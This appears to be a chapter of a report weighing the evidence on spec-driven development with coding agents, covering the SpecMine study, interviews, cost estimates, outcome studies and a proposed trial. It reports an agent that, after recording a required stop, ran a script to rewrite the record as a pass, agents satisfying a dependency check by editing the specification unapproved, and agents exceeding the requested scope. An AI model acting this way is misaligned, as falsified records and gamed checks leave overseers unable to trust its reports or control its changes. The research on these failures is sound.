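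A file's age is a poor guide to whether it is out of date, so it is better to check the file itself. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) examined 367 context files and found that those left unchanged through more commits didn't contain more unresolved references.

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a stricter system. Each part of the program has a specification that lists the other parts it may use, and a check that uses no language model rejects any commit containing an undeclared import. Test results also expire when the code changes, so a part can't keep its "verified" status on old evidence. But an agent can satisfy the import check by adding the new dependency to the specification, and the system accepts this edit without human approval. The specification and the code then agree, even if nobody wanted the dependency. A change in waiting time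 from 21 seconds to 63 would also pass unless a test measured it. The evidence so far comes from agent runs on small tasks.

Checking a program's behavior against a prose specification requires a model or a person to interpret both. One toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues in an interview that a command for verifying code against its specification worked about half the time.

Agents could also update the documents themselves, but they rarely do so unasked. None of the 732 runs in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues changed an instruction file, and only 21 of the 133 runs that followed an outdated path mentioned the problem in the final message. Asking at least makes agents much more likely to report problems. With the added sentence in their instructions, both agents that Xu and Wu tested reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

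Letting the agent rewrite the specification to match the code is riskier, because a bug can become a requirement, as with the double charge. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools draft updates from the code changes and the original requests, and that a person confirm each update.

The best time to ask for that draft is during the change. Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 correct references for a median of 1.7 months, and 2.6% went out of date. People or their agents fixed 61% of those, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

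## Judging whether the work on specifications pays

A team has to write, review and update a specification, and will want to know whether doing so saves more work than it takes. Most of the evidence comes from companies that make tools for working with specifications. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, studied what people do in practice. They interviewed 21 practitioners, analyzed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and built SpecMine, a public collection of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 GitHub repositories.

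### What the files show

Many of those repositories contain homework or one-off experiments, so the researchers focused on 266 that had at least ten stars, an open-source license and ten or more commits to their specifications. OpenSpec, a tool from Fission AI, produced 78% of the 36,890 files in this sample, so the results mostly describe its users' habits.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
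|---|---|---|
| 77.6% of specifications contain implementation detail | Most people specify some of how to build the program | Whether the detail helps the agent |
| 81.5% of files have a single recorded commit | Few files show any later edits | Whether the rest are out of date |
| 98.3% of files with a recorded history have one author | People rarely edit each other's specifications | How many people read them |
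| 68.5% of inline comments come from bots | People leave few comments on GitHub | Whether they discuss specifications elsewhere |

The first figure comes from a language model's reading of 1,000 sampled files. In 58.2% of specifications, implementation detail filled a section or more. The guidance for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to leave such detail out, so practice departs from the advice. But part of the variation comes from the tools. OpenSpec provides a separate file for design, and only 40% of its archived specifications devote a section or more to implementation, compared with at least 94% of the files from some other tools.

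The 81.5% figure mostly reflects how OpenSpec works rather than neglect. The tool writes a new specification for every change and moves it to an archive when the change is complete. A finished record needs no more edits, and the researchers' method loses a file's earlier history when the file moves. About 95% of the archived files have only one recorded commit. OpenSpec also keeps a lasting specification for each part of the system. Of those, 47% have only one commit and 30% have three or more. Even these figures can't measure drift, because a specification needs no edits while the behavior it describes stays the same.

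In 63% of the repositories, only one person had edited a specification. People wrote 545 of the 1,731 inline comments, and only 112 of those 545 started a discussion. The rest were replies, often to a bot. GitHub shows such comments only when a specification goes through a pull request, and a company's team may discuss its specifications in meetings instead. The repositories are also public, so the figures are weak evidence about private projects.

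### Toolmakers' advice and users' practice

Eight of the 21 people interviewed had built and released a tool for spec-driven development, and the other 13 were users. The table shows how many people in each group described each practice, though not everyone discussed every topic.

| Practice | Toolmakers (of 8) | Users (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep implementation detail out of the specification | 6 | 2 |
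| Decide whether to write one by the task's size or complexity | 2 | 6 |
| Decide by risk or uncertainty | 4 | 3 |
| Read specifications in full | 4 | 3 |
| Keep specifications and update them | 5 | 5 |
| Discard them after implementation | 1 | 2 |

Users commonly skip the specification for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts. They also skip it in emergencies, and one said of an urgent production fix that "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". An estimated 82% of the files describe new features, which is consistent with this account.

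Of the 13 users, three read specifications in full, six read them partially, and four mainly had other agents review them. Those who read everything mostly worked in organizations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together. Partial reading is sensible if the reader focuses on the goals and acceptance criteria and leaves the rest to the agent. But nearly everyone had agents draft the specifications, and agents usually wrote the tests too. If nobody reads the draft carefully, an agent can repeat one misunderstanding in the specification, the code and the tests.

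Most toolmakers keep a current specification for each part of the system. Among users, five do the same, while four keep a growing record with a new file for each change. Those who discard specifications keep the design elsewhere, such as in an issue tracker or acceptance tests. A growing record preserves the history of a decision, but an agent may read its old requirements as current.

### More reliable agents, at a price

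Eighteen of the 21 participants said specifications made agents' work more reliable. Users said they debugged less and gave agents longer tasks with less supervision. But models were improving over the same months, and the participants couldn't separate the two effects. One concluded that the improvement "has largely to do with models becoming so much better". Another thought direct prompting was "way better" than detailed plans.

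A team on Reddit reported that runs with a specification typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as runs without one. After months of using specifications, the team wrote that "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is one anonymous report, but its token figure allows a rough calculation. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI cost about $20 per pull request. Two to three times the tokens would add $20 to $40, which is 12 to 24 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $100 an hour. A specification that prevents half an hour of rework would therefore cover its extra token cost, but not if someone also has to spend an hour correcting the specification.

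Ten participants complained about extra time and seven reported faster delivery, though those seven tended to credit AI in general. Five said that specifications made reviewing easier, and four of those five were toolmakers. Several users said that specifications made reviewing harder, because long documents written by agents are hard to read. The median Spec Kit specification in the sample has 1,286 words, which takes about five minutes to read. Deciding whether every requirement is right takes much longer, and reviewers also need to read the plan and the task list.

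Teams benefited most when specifications passed between developers and people in other roles. Three participants from such organizations reported better shared understanding, and one quoted a product owner as saying, "Now I see what my developers are doing". In developer-only teams, the effect was modest or absent. Toolmakers mostly described collaboration as a purpose of specifications, not as a change they had seen.

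The author of a specification does the work now, but much of the benefit goes to the colleague who changes the program next year. This may be why people who introduced the practice to their teams often met resistance. It also means that a study of individual developers over a few weeks could miss the main benefit.

Microsoft is more enthusiastic. Its *Engineering the Frontier Firm* recommends making the specification the one authoritative reference for everyone involved, and warns that faster coding only produces more rework if a team can't communicate its intent. Because Microsoft is reporting on itself and owns GitHub, which makes Spec Kit, the report is weak evidence that the method causes better results, though it is good evidence of how Microsoft wants its teams to work.

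### Studies that measure outcomes

In a 2026 working paper, Hill examines whether spec-driven development reduces defects, using 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. Agarwal and colleagues describe the paper's method but not its result. Hill looks for signs of a specification in the pull request itself, such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the description. A pull request linked to a two-line bug report may count, while one that follows a long specification without mentioning it may not. The study therefore measures whether developers link changes to stated requirements, which they did long before coding agents existed. Careful developers may also be more likely to add such links, so a lower defect rate wouldn't show that the links caused it.

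Claudino and colleagues found a smaller share of bug fixes in projects with better specifications. Those projects also had about half the density of suspected security vulnerabilities, 0.09 per thousand lines of code compared with 0.18. But the relationships were weak. Across all the projects, the correlation between specification score and bug-fix share was −0.21, which corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in the rankings. Every project in the study had specifications, so we can't tell from it what happens without them.

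Controlled comparisons provide better evidence about the agent, but they usually don't include the person using it. *CodeSpec* (2026) compared a system of the same name, which works from executable specifications, with several ordinary agents, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On 200 tasks that required adding a feature to existing software, CodeSpec passed 49.9% of the tests on average, at $0.16 per task, and Claude Code passed 41.1%, at $0.10. The gap in finished features was smaller, with CodeSpec completing 28 of the 200 and Claude Code 23. On a set of 100 tasks, the very simple Mini-SWE-Agent completed 24 and CodeSpec 17. Executable specifications also differ from the Markdown files that most teams use.

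In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, people with the most explicit specifications wrote much better first programs than people with none. But the programs were short, and the experiment used ChatGPT-4o, which is now a very old model.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of a strict process. In its workflow for Claude Code, a person must approve the specification, the plan and the task list before the agent continues. A second agent reviews each document against a fixed list of defects. The main agent then hands each task to a fresh agent, which may change only the files listed in the task. After each group of tasks, the main agent looks for changes that no task declared and must stop if it finds any.

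Nine pieces of work in seven projects used the workflow. Four were software features, and the other five produced books, a research dossier or a research paper. Agents finished 288 of the 581 planned tasks, and two book revisions accounted for all but two of the unfinished ones. For the software features, agents finished 131 of 132 tasks.

The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and the check stopped the work in only four of them. Most of the changes came from a file-syncing program or the authors' own requests, and only one came from an agent carrying out a task. In another case, the main agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the evidence survived. A required stop is only as reliable as whatever enforces it, and here the main agent had to enforce the stop on itself.

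The reviewing agent looks more useful. It reported a defect serious enough to block progress in the first version of 15 of the 20 documents it reviewed, including every specification. Nobody checked how many of these defects were real. The reviews used at least 11.7 million tokens. In the three projects whose transcripts at least partly survive, about three-quarters of the reviewer's recorded tokens went to repeat reviews that the workflow didn't require.

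Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had no comparison group, so they make no claim about what it prevented. They cite a small experiment by Qu and colleagues that did have a comparison group. In 76 pairs of tasks, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without a statement of what was allowed, and in none when the prompt ended with one. A few sentences about scope, which take almost no effort to write or review, made a clear difference, and the evidence for them is clearer than any for complete workflows.

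### When to write one

According to Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026), some teams give agents little structure and rely on improving models, while others prefer defined workflows and detailed specifications. A team can choose between these approaches for each task, and four questions about the task can guide the choice.

| Factor | A short prompt is probably enough | Write the requirements down first |
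|---|---|---|
| Cost of failure | Mistakes are cheap and easy to see | A mistake could do serious harm before anyone notices |
| Availability of tests | Trusted tests or an existing program settle the behavior | The agent would have to write all the tests |
| Familiarity of the software | Many similar programs exist | Important rules exist only inside the company |
| Task size | One person can review the change in one sitting | Agents will work unattended, or several people depend on the result |

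The first consideration should be how much damage a failure could do, because serious damage can justify a written rule even for a tiny task. In the experiments with missing instructions, agents often noticed when they lacked a goal but almost never asked about a missing prohibition, so whoever writes the specification can't count on a question before the damage happens. Toolmakers were more likely than users to decide by risk, and here their advice seems better than common practice.

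Tests affect how much of a specification to write and what to put in it. The agents that built a C compiler could compare its output with that of an existing one, which settled far more questions than a document could. When no such reference exists, a person should write or at least approve the acceptance criteria, because agents' own tests miss many faults. The interviews offer some support for this. Two of the 11 participants who set acceptance criteria or checked the tests themselves described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. However, the groups are small, and people with easier projects may find criteria easier to write.

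Familiarity matters because a model's training already covers how most common software behaves. Participants added detail about internal interfaces, business rules and team conventions, which an agent can't guess. By contrast, the overviews of existing code that Gloaguen and colleagues tested didn't help agents find the relevant files. In an existing project, the specification should therefore focus on what an agent can't learn from the code, such as why a rule exists and which behavior customers rely on.

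The evidence on task size is mostly opinion, but the sources agree that specifications are more useful for larger tasks. Microsoft (2026) says that working from prompts alone can suit simple tasks but often struggles as scope and complexity grow, and the users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed follow much the same rule. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) describes a developer who used the full process for one feature of a hobby app and met "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits for the agent. But size alone is a poor guide, because a one-line change to a payment function can do more harm than a new settings page.

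If all four answers favor a short prompt, as they do for adding the current date to a time-tracking app, the team can skip the specification. If the only concern is that a failure would be serious, the team should write down the dangerous rule and a test for it. The retry program needs the sentence about payments and a simulated bank that loses a confirmation, but it probably doesn't need a design document. For a new billing system, failures would be serious, the rules are private and there is no existing program to copy. The team should write a full specification, and someone who knows the business should read every requirement.

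### A trial that would settle it

These rules rest on a mixture of small experiments, interviews and judgment. A proper trial would give developers the same tasks and the same model, and assign each developer at random to a way of working for each task. Agarwal and colleagues suggest three:

1. The developer writes a specification, and the agent receives it.
2. The developer writes a specification but withholds it from the agent.
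3. The developer writes no specification.

The second condition is the most informative, because writing a specification may help mainly by making the developer think. If the second group did better than the third, the thinking would help even when the agent never sees the text. If the first did better than the second, the document itself would help the agent. If the first two did equally well, a few minutes of planning might replace much of the process, and Grove's case for the specification as the new source would be weaker.

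The trial would have to count all the time people spend, including writing, answering the agent's questions, reviewing and repairing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports data from more than 10,000 developers who used AI tools, with 98% more pull requests but 91% longer review times and no improvement in delivery. A trial that stopped timing when the agent finished would have missed the extra review time.

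People who don't know which condition produced a program should judge its quality, using tests written before the trial. Several months later, other developers should change each program, with half of the developers using its specification and half working without it. The researchers could then measure how long the changes take, how many existing behaviors break and how many defects users have reported. This would test whether specifications help future colleagues, which short experiments leave out.

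Such a trial would need about 390 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of acceptable programs, at the usual 5% significance level. With three groups and three hours per task, that comes to roughly 3,500 hours, or about two years of one engineer's working time, not counting the time to make the later changes. If the true rise were from 50% to 70%, about 93 tasks per group would be enough.

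*Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, 2026), published in January, describes a design for an empirical study of the practice. Any such study has to deal with new models being released before it ends. The researchers should keep the original model for the main comparison, then repeat a sample of the tasks with the newest one. If specifications help less with the newer model, that would suggest they had mostly been making up for the old model's weaknesses.
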